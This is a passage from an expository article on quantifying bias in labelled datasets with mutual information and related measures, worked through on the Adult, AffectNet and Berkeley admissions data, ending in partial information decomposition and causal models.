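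For the same reason, the total can be divided up in other ways than in the last column. Whether a face is labelled happy carries 0.021 bits about gender, and whether it is labelled angry carries 0.014 bits, so "happy" matters more by this calculation. The two figures add up to more than 0.028 bits because they overlap, since a face labelled angry is not labelled happy.

PMI has no lower limit, and its upper limit depends on how rare the combination is. The normalised version, NPMI, divides by the surprise of the combination itself:

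NPMI(a,y) = PMI(a,y) / log₂(1/p(a,y)).

Normalised pointwise mutual information is −1 when a group and a class never occur together, 0 when they are independent, and 1 when they occur only together. In AffectNet, it is −0.16 for women and "angry" and 0.13 for women and "happy".

### Cramér's V and a comparison on 20 datasets

The main rival to the entropy-based scores is Cramér's V, which uses the chi-squared statistic from classical statistics. For each cell of the table, the analyst squares the difference between the actual and the expected count and divides by the expected count. The sum over all cells is χ², and

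V = √( (χ²/n) / m ),

where n is the number of people and m is one less than the number of groups or of classes, whichever is smaller. V is 0 under independence and at most 1.

In the Adult table, every cell differs from its expected count by 38 people. The expected counts are 142, 71, 458 and 229, so χ² is about 40 and V is √(40/900), or 0.21. V is 0.19 for gender and emotion in AffectNet and 0.14 for the invented promotions.

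In 2023, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared V, two other scores that use χ², both directions of Theil's U and the joint-entropy version of normalised mutual information on 20 sets of face images labelled by emotion. The sets ranged from about 200 to about 290,000 images. FairFace again supplied the gender, race and age groups. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the datasets in the same order. The average correlation over the three attributes was at least 0.91 for every pair of measures, and was lowest between the two directions of Theil's U.

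The entropy-based scores were very low for all the datasets, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues took as a sign of low sensitivity. They recommended V for its more natural range and because there are published thresholds for it. As they state the thresholds, a V below 0.1 is weak and one below 0.3 is medium when m is 1, which makes both Adult and AffectNet medium. (Many statisticians instead take 0.1 and 0.3 as the points where weak and medium associations begin, and would call both weak.)

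The scores are low mostly because mutual information varies roughly with the square of V when the dependence is weak. In bits, it is close to m × V² / (2 ln 2), so halving V cuts it to a quarter. For Adult, the approximation gives 0.032 bits, against an exact value of 0.035. Squaring makes small values smaller but doesn't change the order of the datasets, which helps to explain why the measures agreed so well. The choice of datasets may also have contributed to the agreement. All 20 use nearly the same emotions and the same demographic categories, so their entropies probably differ less than those of Adult and the promotions.

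The form of bias depended on where the images came from. Laboratory datasets had little dependence between emotion and gender or age, since most laboratories photographed each person with every expression, but they had the worst representation imbalance because they used few people. Datasets collected through internet searches had more dependence between emotion and gender or age, but less representation imbalance.

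Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared NPMI with Ducher's Z, a measure from biology, for single combinations of group and class. Z is the difference between a combination's actual and expected share, divided by the largest difference possible in that direction given the sizes of the group and the class. For women in AffectNet, Z is −0.44 for "angry" and 0.18 for "happy". The two measures ranked combinations almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the researchers preferred Z because NPMI behaves oddly when a combination is very rare.

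Their example is FER+, a set of about 32,000 images. It has no faces of people over 70 labelled "disgust", and both NPMI and Z are −1 for that combination. It has a few faces in that age group labelled "fear", far fewer than expected, and for these NPMI is only −0.22, while Z is −0.9.

The jump comes from the formula. Suppose a dataset has 30,000 images and the expected count for a cell under independence is 40. If the cell has four images, NPMI is −0.26, and if it has one, NPMI is −0.36. Removing that last image takes NPMI to −1, while Z moves only from −0.975 to −1. An analyst who sorts combinations by NPMI will find every empty cell at the bottom of the list, including cells that are empty by chance.

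### Large label sets, captions and text

Rare combinations are a bigger problem when there are thousands of labels. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, worked with Open Images, a public set of photographs with nearly 20,000 possible labels, from "cat" to "blowing out candles". They wanted to find the labels most strongly associated with "woman" rather than "man". For each label, they subtracted its PMI with "man" from its PMI with "woman". The overall frequencies cancel, which leaves the logarithm of a ratio of two rates:

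PMI(woman,y) − PMI(man,y) = log [ P(y | woman) / P(y | man) ].

They then ranked the labels by this difference and by several others, including the ordinary rate gap. The rate gap favoured common labels, such as "Happiness" and "Fashion" (each on more than 100,000 images), while PMI favoured rare ones, such as "Treggings" (126). The formula does not favour rare labels in principle, but a rare label can reach an extreme ratio when only one image pairs it with one of the genders. Differences in NPMI picked out both rare labels, such as "Dido Flip" (140), and common ones, such as "Long Hair" (56,832), so Aka and colleagues recommended NPMI. *Stranger Things* (2026) gives a similar reason for using NPMI to measure which objects usually appear together in photographs.

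NPMI has a drawback in this role because the two terms of the difference have different denominators. Suppose 10% of the photographs in a collection show a man and 5% show a woman, and a label appears on 10% of the photographs in each group but on 2% of all photographs. The rates are equal, so the PMI difference is zero. But NPMI is 0.35 for men and 0.30 for women, because there are more photographs of men. Analysts who use NPMI to find suspicious labels should therefore check the rates before drawing conclusions.

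*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) applied PMI to a much larger collection, 400 million captioned images from the web that developers use to train image models. Software located about 200 million people in the images, guessed their gender and race, and wrote a description of each person. The researchers then calculated PMI between each of 14 combinations of gender and race and the topics of the descriptions. The topics with the highest values included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women.

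Girrbach and colleagues also compared each group's share of the images whose original captions contain crime-related words with its share of the whole collection. The share was 57% higher for men, 206% higher for Middle Eastern people and 22% lower for white people. PMI is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, so a rise of 206%, a factor of 3.06, is 1.6 bits. The racial categories are rough, however. Two human annotators agreed with each other about race only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

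Studies of text often deal with rare words by setting a minimum count. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) used PMI to compare SNLI, a set of sentences written by people, with versions written by language models, considering only pairs of words that occur together at least three times. In both the human and the machine versions, words for men were associated with violence, work and physical activity. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, applied the same log ratio as Aka and colleagues to generated text and left out words that occur only once. A minimum count is cruder than normalisation, but it prevents a word or pair that appears only once from ranking highest.

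PMI can also measure stereotypes in the text used to train language models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people, and compared how strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" and with "diligent" in the training text. Larger differences tended to go with stronger stereotypical preferences in the models. However, PMI is calculated only from how often words occur near each other, so a sentence denying that Italy is full of lazy people raises the association as much as one asserting it.

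## How mutual information converts into rate gaps and impact ratios

Few people can tell whether 0.035 bits of mutual information is a lot, but a rate gap of 19 percentage points is easy to picture. Both measures are zero when label and group are independent, as Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out in *INFOFAIR*. To convert any other value, an analyst also needs the group sizes and the overall share of people with the favourable label.

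### From a rate gap to bits

The conversion uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

KL divergence is zero if P and Q are the same. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)* gives the example of a lender that approves 80% of one group and 30% of another. The divergence of the first group from the second is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or 0.53 nats. The divergence of the second from the first is 0.58 nats, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions.

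Mutual information is the average KL divergence of each group's labels from the labels of the whole dataset:

I(Y;A) = Σ p(a) KL( P(Y|A = a) ‖ P(Y) ).

For a binary label and two groups, let p be one group's share of the dataset, q the overall favourable rate and d that group's rate minus the other's. The overall rate is the weighted average of the two group rates, so the first group's rate is q + (1−p)d and the other's is q − pd. The smaller group's rate is therefore further from the overall rate. In the Adult table, men's rate is 0.063 above the overall rate and women's is 0.127 below it.

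If a group's rate differs from q by a small amount ε, its KL divergence is

(q+ε) ln(1 + ε/q) + (1−q−ε) ln(1 − ε/(1−q)) ≈ ε² / (2q(1−q)) nats.

The approximation replaces ln(1+x) with x − x²/2. The terms in ε cancel, which leaves only the square. Putting in the two groups' differences and averaging gives

I ≈ [ p(1−p)²d² + (1−p)p²d² ] / (2q(1−q)) = p(1−p)d² / (2q(1−q)) nats.

For Adult, this is (2/3 × 1/3 × 0.19²) / (2 × 0.237 × 0.763), or 0.022 nats (0.032 bits). The formula is the same as the earlier approximation from Cramér's V, because V² equals p(1−p)d² / (q(1−q)) when there are two groups and two classes.

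A given rate gap produces more mutual information when the groups are close to equal in size and when the favourable label is either rare or nearly universal.

Solving for d converts mutual information back into a gap:

d ≈ √( 2q(1−q) I / (p(1−p)) ).

For the Adult dataset, the exact mutual information of 0.035 bits (0.0245 nats) converts to a gap of 0.20, close to the true 0.19. The group rates would then be 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women, giving an impact ratio of 0.34, compared with the true 0.37. But the formula doesn't show which group has the higher rate. Rates of 0.17 for men and 0.37 for women would give about the same mutual information but an impact ratio of 0.46.

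### An upper limit on the gap

The approximation can be too high or too low. An exact upper limit on the gap comes from total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

For a binary label, the total variation distance between two groups is the size of the rate gap. With more classes, it is the share of one group's labels that would have to change for its distribution to match the other group's. AWS's *Total Variation Distance (TVD)* gives the same interpretation. In the earlier example of job applicants, where men got most of the full-time posts and women most of the part-time ones, the distance is 0.30, even though both groups were hired at the same rate.

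Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P,Q)² nats.

The two groups' total variation distances from the whole dataset are (1−p)d and pd. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group and averaging gives

I ≥ 2p(1−p)²d² + 2(1−p)p²d² = 2p(1−p)d²,

so that

d ≤ √( I / (2p(1−p)) ), with I in nats.

For Adult, the gap can be no wider than √(0.0245 / 0.444), or 0.23. Calculating this limit requires only the mutual information and the share of men, not the overall rate q. The limit is close to the true gap when q is near one half, and looser when the favourable label is rare or nearly universal.

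### The parity bound of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved a similar bound. They wanted to transform people's features into a representation, Z, that anyone could use to train a classifier without producing a large rate gap. They showed that the mutual information between Z and the protected attribute limits the gap in the predictions of every classifier that uses only Z. A low I(Y;A) in the labels gives no such guarantee, because a classifier can use whatever the features reveal about the group.

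Information theory already guaranteed that no processing of Z can add information about the group, so I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A). Gupta and colleagues point out that this fact alone says nothing about the rate gap. Their proof adds the missing step with a refined version of Pinsker's inequality. When the gap is small, their result is approximately

d ≤ √( 2 I(Z;A) / (p(1−p)) ).

This limit is twice as high as the one in the previous section. With the Adult figure of 0.0245 nats, it would be 0.47 instead of 0.23. It is higher because Gupta and colleagues use the full sum of absolute differences, when half is enough. A classifier widens the gap most by predicting the favourable label for every value of Z that is more common in one group, and those values account for only half of the sum. With equal groups and 0.01 nats of mutual information, their formula gives a limit of 0.28, but no classifier could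 exceed 0.14.

They also tested the theorem on the Adult dataset by training representations with penalties of different strengths. The mutual information always stayed above the minimum that the theorem requires for the observed gap, and the gap narrowed as the mutual information fell.

Their version for more than two groups is much weaker, because it depends on the square of the smallest group's share. If that group makes up 1% of the dataset, the formula rules out the largest possible gap only when mutual information is below 0.00005 nats. A tighter limit follows from applying Pinsker's inequality to two groups at a time. For groups with shares p₁ and p₂,

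d ≤ √( I (p₁+p₂) / (2p₁p₂) ).

If the groups make up 1% and 49.5% of the dataset, this rules out a gap of 1 whenever mutual information is below about 0.02 nats.

### Where the conversion is misleading

The Adult table is an easy case, since both groups are large and the High label is fairly common. The table below adds three invented datasets:

| | Group rates | Gap | Impact ratio | Mutual information (bits) | Approximation (bits) | Upper limit on gap |
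|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30, 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.23 |
| Equal groups, common label | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Equal groups, rare label | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.23 |
| 1% minority | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.59 |

The two datasets with equally sized groups have the same rate gap of 0.10, but mutual information is five times as high in the one where the label is rare. In this comparison, mutual information behaves more like the impact ratio than the rate gap.

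In the last, more worrying dataset, half of the majority has the favourable label but no one in the minority does. Learning that a person belongs to the minority removes almost a full bit of uncertainty about the label. But only one person in a hundred belongs to it, so mutual information, which averages over everyone, is only 0.01 bits. An analyst who looked only at mutual information would rank this dataset close to the one with rates of 0.50 and 0.40. For a 1% minority, mutual information cannot exceed 0.081 bits, the entropy of group membership, however badly the minority is treated.

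One remedy is to count both groups equally. AWS's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)* defines such a measure:

JS = ½ [ KL(P₁‖P) + KL(P₂‖P) ],

where P₁ and P₂ are the two groups' label distributions and P is their simple average. Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information that the dataset would have if the groups were the same size and their rates stayed the same. For the 1% minority it is 0.31 bits, about thirty times the ordinary figure. Gupta and colleagues show that mutual information is itself a Jensen–Shannon divergence in which each group's weight is its share of the data, so the only difference between the two measures is the weighting.

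Mutual information also has no fixed value that corresponds to a legal threshold. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. It treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the ratio of hiring rates as the rule's statistical basis. With two equal groups and an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, mutual information is 0.0004 bits at hiring rates of 0.05 and 0.04, 0.007 bits at 0.50 and 0.40, and 0.056 bits at 0.95 and 0.76. Any single cut-off in bits would therefore be too strict or too lenient for some employers.

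### Žliobaitė's comparison

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, recommended against using mutual information to quantify discrimination. She compared it with other measures on artificial data with known amounts of discrimination. Each dataset had 10,000 people with random scores and random groups. To add discrimination, she selected a fraction of the people and reassigned their groups so that the highest scores among them belonged to the favoured group. A fraction of 0 meant no discrimination and 1 meant as much as possible. She then gave the favourable label to the people with the highest scores overall. She varied the fraction, the group sizes and the share of people given the favourable label, and averaged 100 runs for each setting.

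She tested the ordinary rate gap, which she calls the mean difference, and mutual information divided by the geometric mean of the two entropies. She also tested the normalised difference, which is the gap divided by the largest gap that the group sizes and the overall rate allow:

δ = d / d_max, where d_max = min( q/p, (1−q)/(1−p) ),

and p is the favoured group's share. In the Adult table, the gap would be widest if all 213 High labels belonged to men, whose rate would then be 213/600, or 0.355. The actual gap of 0.19 is 54% of that.

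The normalised difference matched the true amount of discrimination in every setting. The other two measures were inaccurate when the data were unbalanced. When the disadvantaged group made up 90% of the population and 90% of the population had the favourable label, both measures were close to zero even if discrimination was near its maximum.

Žliobaitė also objected that mutual information has no sign to show which group is favored, and that it is non-linear, so it understates discrimination in the middle of the range. With groups of equal size and an overall rate of one half, a rate gap of 1 gives 1 bit, but a gap of 0.5 gives only 0.19 bits.

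The normalised difference had an advantage in this test, however. Within the selected fraction of people, the gap is as wide as the totals allow, and among the rest it is about zero. The gap in the whole dataset is therefore the selected fraction multiplied by d_max, so dividing by d_max is bound to recover the fraction. The test also counts a dataset as maximally discriminatory if the gap could not be wider, even when it is narrow. In the example with 90% and 90%, everyone in the favoured group has the favourable label, but so do 89% of the disadvantaged group. A gap of 0.11 is arguably a fair description of that dataset.

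The objections about sign and non-linearity are correct but easy to work around. Taking the square root of mutual information largely removes the non-linearity, and the group rates show the direction. In Žliobaitė's own overview of measures, mutual information is the only one that applies directly to every type of protected attribute and label she considered, including numerical ones. For numerical labels such as pay, the rate gap becomes a gap in means.

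She also advised against ratios because they can be extreme when the favourable label is rare. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) likewise notes that small changes in low rates can change the ratio a lot. If one group's rate falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while the other's stays at 0.11, the impact ratio halves but the gap widens by only 0.01.

### Uniform Bias

Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, consider both the gap and the impact ratio inadequate and propose a measure called Uniform Bias:

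UB(a,y) = 1 − P(Y = y | A = a) / P(Y = y).

In the version of Adult with 32,561 records, 1,179 of the 10,771 women have the High label. At the overall rate of 24%, 2,594 of them would have it. Uniform Bias is 0.55, meaning 55% of the High labels expected for women are missing. A negative value means a group has more High labels than expected.

Uniform Bias equals 1 − 2^PMI, where PMI is pointwise mutual information in bits. It also equals one minus the "elift" ratio, which Žliobaitė's survey traces to a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and colleagues. The formula therefore predates the name, but expressing it as a share of missing labels makes it easier to understand than either older version.

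Scarone and colleagues support their measure with invented datasets of 1,000 people in which the gap and the impact ratio stay the same while Uniform Bias changes. In one series, the protected group's rate is always 0.2 and the other group's is always 0.8, and only the group sizes vary. Adding mutual information gives a fuller comparison:

| Protected group's share | Gap | Impact ratio | Uniform Bias | Mutual information (bits) |
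|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.278 |
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.006 |

Scarone and colleagues regard it as a flaw that the gap and the ratio are the same for all these datasets. The datasets can also be read as showing a flaw in Uniform Bias. In every row, members of the protected group are a quarter as likely as others to have the favourable label. Yet in the first row Uniform Bias is far below 0.10, the level that Scarone and colleagues treat as acceptable in their examples. Uniform Bias compares the protected group's rate with the overall rate, and in that row the group is so large that the two rates are nearly equal. An analyst who used Uniform Bias alone would therefore miss a small privileged group.

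Uniform Bias measures bias against small minorities much better than mutual information does. It stays high as the protected group shrinks, and it reaches its maximum of 1 for the 1% minority that never has the favourable label.

Scarone and colleagues also apply Uniform Bias to COMPAS, a dataset of 60,798 US records in which people accused or convicted of crimes are scored as having a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. About 13% of non-white people have a high score, compared with 8% of white people. For the high score, Uniform Bias is −0.18 for non-white people and 0.33 for white people. A high score is unfavourable, so the positive value means white people are better off. The mutual information between race and score is only about 0.010 bits, the same as for the 1% minority, although here the groups are large and the differences in rates are much smaller.

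### What fairness toolkits report

Most fairness toolkits measure datasets with gaps and ratios. *OxonFair* (2024) names IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn as the two most popular. AIF360's dataset measures include the rate gap and the impact ratio, but not mutual information. For more than two groups, Fairlearn defines the gap as the largest between any two, a definition Gupta and colleagues adopted. Google Cloud's *Data bias metrics for Agent Platform* describes the difference in group sizes divided by the total, and the difference between groups in the share of positive labels.

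Amazon's SageMaker Clarify has the widest choice of information-theoretic measures among these products. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight measures for datasets, including the rate gap, KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance. Mutual information is not on the list, but Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between group and label when the groups are weighted equally. It is also safer than KL divergence, which is infinite if one group has a label that the other never has. Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. AWS's *Clarify availability change* advises users to calculate the measures themselves with ordinary data software, describing them as "standardized arithmetic". Mutual information takes only a few more lines of code, so the difficulty of calculating it is unlikely to explain why toolkits leave it out.

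A more likely reason is that laws and company policies refer to rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that legal frameworks widely use equality of rates to assess decisions that have no objectively correct label. A manager can also understand a gap of 19 percentage points without training, see which group is behind, and compare the gap with last year's even if the mix of applicants has changed. Toolkits also concentrate on models, and *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) observes that they often treat datasets as a side issue. A developer who measures the gap in a model's predictions will naturally want the same measure for the labels.

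Rate gaps become less convenient as the number of groups grows. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) divided the people in the Adult dataset by race, sex and relationship status, with two values each, which gave eight groups and 28 pairs to compare. Mutual information covers all eight groups in one number. Monnier and colleagues warn that raw values for different fairness criteria are not on a common scale, so a value for independence should not be compared directly with one for separation.

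## When a dependence between label and group counts as bias

Mutual information above zero shows that label and group are associated in the records. To conclude that the dataset is biased, in the sense that it records an unjustified disadvantage, an analyst needs three more premises:

1. The label measures what it should.
2. The records come from the right reference population.
3. No legitimate factor explains the difference.

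A critic who rejects any of these premises can accept the calculation and still deny the bias. (The dependence must also be larger than chance alone would produce.)

### Whether the label measures what it should

The label in the Adult dataset records income, not pay for equal work, so someone who earns a high hourly wage but works few hours can have the Low label. A critic can therefore object that 0.035 bits of dependence between sex and income is not evidence that employers pay women less for the same job.

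Even so, a model learns the label as it stands. If an employer treats a prediction of low income as a sign of low ability, the mismatch between income and ability harms women whatever its cause, and the dataset is biased for that use. The objection shows that the data don't prove pay discrimination, but they are still unsuitable for judging ability. Fixing that requires a better label rather than a rebalanced dataset.

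A model can also be biased when its predictions agree with the labels. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes a company whose past hiring scores were based partly on an aptitude test that favours one sex and is not essential to the job. A model that perfectly reproduces those scores satisfies separation, because its predictions never differ between men and women with the same label, but it also repeats the test's bias.

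### Whether the sample is the right population

The best-known dataset in this debate covers graduate applications to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. According to R Documentation's *University California Berkeley Graduate Admissions*, about 44% of the 8,442 male applicants and 35% of the 4,321 female applicants were admitted, across roughly 101 departments and programmes. The mutual information between sex and admission is about 0.005 bits.

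Many retellings use only the six largest departments. Among their 4,526 applicants, the admission rates were 45% for men and 30% for women, and the mutual information is 0.015 bits, nearly three times the university-wide figure. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one describes the whole university. It still leaves out people who never applied, and almost twice as many men as women applied.

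A dependence between label and group in a sample may not exist in the population of interest. A model trained on the sample would still learn from that dependence. The difference between sample and population matters most when someone uses a dataset as evidence about an institution, or trains a model on one population and applies it to another.

### Berkeley before and after conditioning on department

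The premise that no legitimate factor explains the difference is the most disputed one. Analysts can test a proposed factor X with conditional mutual information, the average dependence among people who share a value of X:

I(Y;A|X) = Σ p(x) I(Y;A|X = x).

It is zero only if label and group are independent at every value of X. Some fairness criteria for databases take this form.

At Berkeley, departments chose their own students, so the obvious factor is the department. The percentages and bits below follow from the counts in the University of Toronto's *Results*, a statistical printout for the six largest departments:

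| Department | Applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% | 0.0147 |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% | 0.0003 |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% | 0.0006 |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% | 0.0003 |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% | 0.0012 |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% | 0.0004 |
| All six | 4,526 | 41% | 45% | 30% | 0.0149 |

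Weighting each department by its share of the applicants gives

I(Y;A|X) = 933/4526 × 0.0147 + … + 714/4526 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0035 bits.

Conditioning on department removes about three quarters of the original 0.0149 bits of mutual information. Department A accounts for 88% of what remains, and it admitted women at a higher rate than men, the reverse of the overall pattern. The other five departments together show no more dependence than chance would produce.

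The gap arises because men and women tended to apply to different departments. Just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted almost two thirds of their applicants. If every department had admitted men and women at the same rate, 45.1% of the men and 29.5% of the women would still have got in, a slightly wider gap than the real one.

Mutual information has no sign, so finding out which group benefits requires comparing rates. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page, applies each sex's admission rates to the same mix of departments and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found a similar pattern across the whole University of California, Berkeley. Few departments treated men and women significantly differently, and about as many favoured women as favoured men. Pooling the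 departments' results showed a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or reverses when the data are split into groups. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (Refsmmat Report, 2016) found that an associate dean feared a discrimination lawsuit against Berkeley but that nobody filed one, contrary to what textbooks often say.

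### How conditioning can create dependence

Conditioning can create dependence as well as reduce it, as with the exclusive-or. An example from Dutta and colleagues shows that conditioning can create dependence in an ordinary audit too.

Suppose 400 people apply for a programming job: 100 men and 100 women who can code well, and 100 of each who can't. A biased coding test gives one point for ability and an extra point to every man. The company reads samples of each applicant's code instead of relying on the test, and hires exactly the 200 people who can code well, half of them women. Sex and hiring are independent, so their mutual information is zero.

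An auditor who regards the test as a legitimate factor now conditions on it. Everyone with 0 points is a woman without ability, and everyone with 2 points is a man with ability, so men and women can't be compared at either score. The 200 people with 1 point are the women with ability and the men without it. The company hired all of those women and none of those men, so hiring and gender share one bit of mutual information in this group. Because the group is half of the sample, the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits. The auditor would conclude that the company discriminates against men, when it has only avoided repeating the test's bias against women.

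In department A at Berkeley, the 108 women who applied could have been better qualified on average than the 825 men, in which case their higher admission rate would be fair. We can't tell from the counts, because they don't include qualifications.

Selecting records is also a form of conditioning. A dataset of only the people who scored 1 point would show a dependence between sex and hiring that doesn't exist among all applicants. Many real datasets contain only people who passed some earlier filter, which is a second reason to ask about the reference population.

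### Which factors are legitimate

A calculation can show that a factor accounts for a dependence, but not whether the factor justifies it. In an invented firm with 100 men and 100 women, 80 of the men and 20 of the women work in sales, and everyone in sales gets a bonus while nobody else does. The mutual information between sex and bonus is 0.28 bits, and conditioning on job reduces it to zero. If employees chose their jobs freely, the job may be a good explanation. If the firm steered women away from sales, it discriminated through job assignment, and conditioning on job hides that discrimination.

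Legislators and courts have partly decided which factors can justify a difference between groups. Dutta and colleagues cite the US Equal Pay Act, which allows differences in pay based on merit or seniority, and the business necessity defence in US employment law. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer because its aptitude tests were not related to the job. Whether a factor is acceptable also depends on the decision. Lifting strength, for example, is relevant to a firefighter's work but not to a programmer's.

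Whether the Berkeley figures show bias depends on the accusation, and Navarro and Foxcroft remark in their statistics textbook that statistics solves only part of the problem. The figures largely clear the admissions committees of treating women worse than men who applied to the same department, but they don't show that women had an equal chance of graduate study. The Refsmmat Report suggests that the bias lay earlier, in an education that led women to different fields. It also notes that the humanities had less money to support graduate students than science and engineering did. A university or government that distributes such money can't answer a charge of bias simply by pointing to women's choices.

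Even if earlier injustice could have affected every factor, a factor can still explain a dependence between label and group when the analyst asks only what one decision-maker did with the applicants it had. That is often the right question in a legal dispute. Whether to train a model on the data is a broader question, because the model can reproduce an old disadvantage even when no admissions officer was at fault.

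The opposite mistake is to accept too many factors. An analyst who conditions on enough columns of a finite dataset will put each person alone in a cell. No one can then be compared with anyone else in the same cell, so the computed conditional mutual information is zero however unfair the decisions were.

### How zero can hide injustice

Zero mutual information between label and group does not prove fairness. A firm could have 100 men and 100 women, with 20 strong performers in each group. It promotes the 20 strong men and 20 women chosen without regard to performance, only 4 of whom are strong. Both sexes have a promotion rate of 20%, so I(Y;A) is zero, yet 16 strong women were denied promotions they had earned.

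Conditioning on performance reveals the problem. All the strong men were promoted, but only a fifth of the strong women were. Among the other employees, a fifth of the women and none of the men were promoted. These differences cancel in the totals, but the conditional mutual information is 0.21 bits. An analyst can find this only if the dataset contains a sound measure of performance. If the only record is a rating by the manager who chose the wrong women, the rating may well match those choices and hide the problem.

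The unfair labelling and unfair sampling that Kamishima and colleagues call negative legacy can also result in zero mutual information between label and group. As an example of unfair labelling, suppose that minority customers expect a bank to refuse them, so only those in a strong position apply. Of 100 minority applicants, 80 would repay a loan, compared with 60 of 100 majority applicants. The bank approves 60 from each group, all of whom would repay. The labels don't depend on group, but the bank has refused 20 creditworthy minority applicants and no creditworthy majority applicants.

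As an example of unfair sampling, suppose instead that 100 people from each group ask for a loan. The bank assesses every majority customer and approves 60. It turns away 60 minority customers without recording them, and approves 24 of the remaining 40. In the bank's files, the approval rate is 60% for both groups. Among everyone who asked, the rates are 60% and 24%, and the mutual information is about 0.10 bits.

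Kamishima and colleagues point out that some types of classification algorithm avoid the problem of a biased sample. But someone first has to know about the people the bank turned away, and the bank's files don't include them.

### Partial information decomposition

Conditional mutual information can raise a false alarm, as with the coding test, while ordinary mutual information can miss injustice or include differences that a legitimate factor explains. Dutta and colleagues tried to separate these cases with partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that splits what two variables reveal about a third into four parts. For a prediction Ŷ, a factor X and a group A, the parts are:

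- unique information about the group that is in Ŷ but not in X,
- unique information about the group that is in X but not in Ŷ,
- redundant information, which is in both,
- synergistic information, which appears only when Ŷ and X are combined.

Dutta and Hamman (2023) use addresses to illustrate redundant and synergistic information in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*. A zip code and a county may reveal the same thing about a person's race, which is redundant information. The digits of a zip code may reveal race only when combined, which is synergistic information.

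The two familiar measures each combine two of the parts:

I(Ŷ;A) = unique in Ŷ + redundant,

I(Ŷ;A|X) = unique in Ŷ + synergistic.

Conditioning removes redundant information and adds synergistic information, so dependence can fall or rise. In the coding test example, none of the information about the hiring decision is redundant or unique, and all 0.5 bits are synergistic.

Dutta and colleagues call a feature critical if the job requires the employer to weigh it even when doing so disadvantages a group. They propose exempting redundant information, because the critical feature already contains it, but not unique information. They apply this to predictions, but the arithmetic is the same for recorded decisions.

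These equations don't determine the sizes of the parts, since there are more unknowns than equations. *Extracting Unique Information Through Markov Relations* (2022) explains that the framework's basic axioms allow several definitions, and that researchers have proposed various ones. Dutta and colleagues use the 2014 definition by Bertschinger and colleagues, in which the unique information is the lowest conditional mutual information among all possible datasets with the same relation between Ŷ and A and the same relation between X and A.

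Under this definition, the unique information for Berkeley is zero, because the actual applications and overall admission rates are compatible with departments that treat men and women identically. All 0.0149 bits of mutual information between gender and admission are redundant, and the 0.0035 bits left after conditioning on department are synergistic. If department is a legitimate factor, the whole gap in overall admission rates is exempt.

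However, unique information would also be zero if every department had admitted 44.5% of its male applicants and 30.4% of its female applicants, because the overall rates and the pattern of applications would be unchanged. Women would then be worse off in all six departments, and conditional mutual information would be about 0.011 bits, three times its real value. Unique information does not depend on how each department treats its own applicants, so it is a poor test for the question Bickel and his colleagues asked. Dutta and colleagues describe it as a conservative lower limit that avoids false alarms but misses some bias.

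### Adding causes

To find the bias that unique information misses, Dutta and colleagues turn to causality. They assume a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes. The causes include hidden factors, U, such as a person's inner ability, that are independent of the group. Total disparity is then

I(A;Ŷ,U) = I(A;Ŷ|U).

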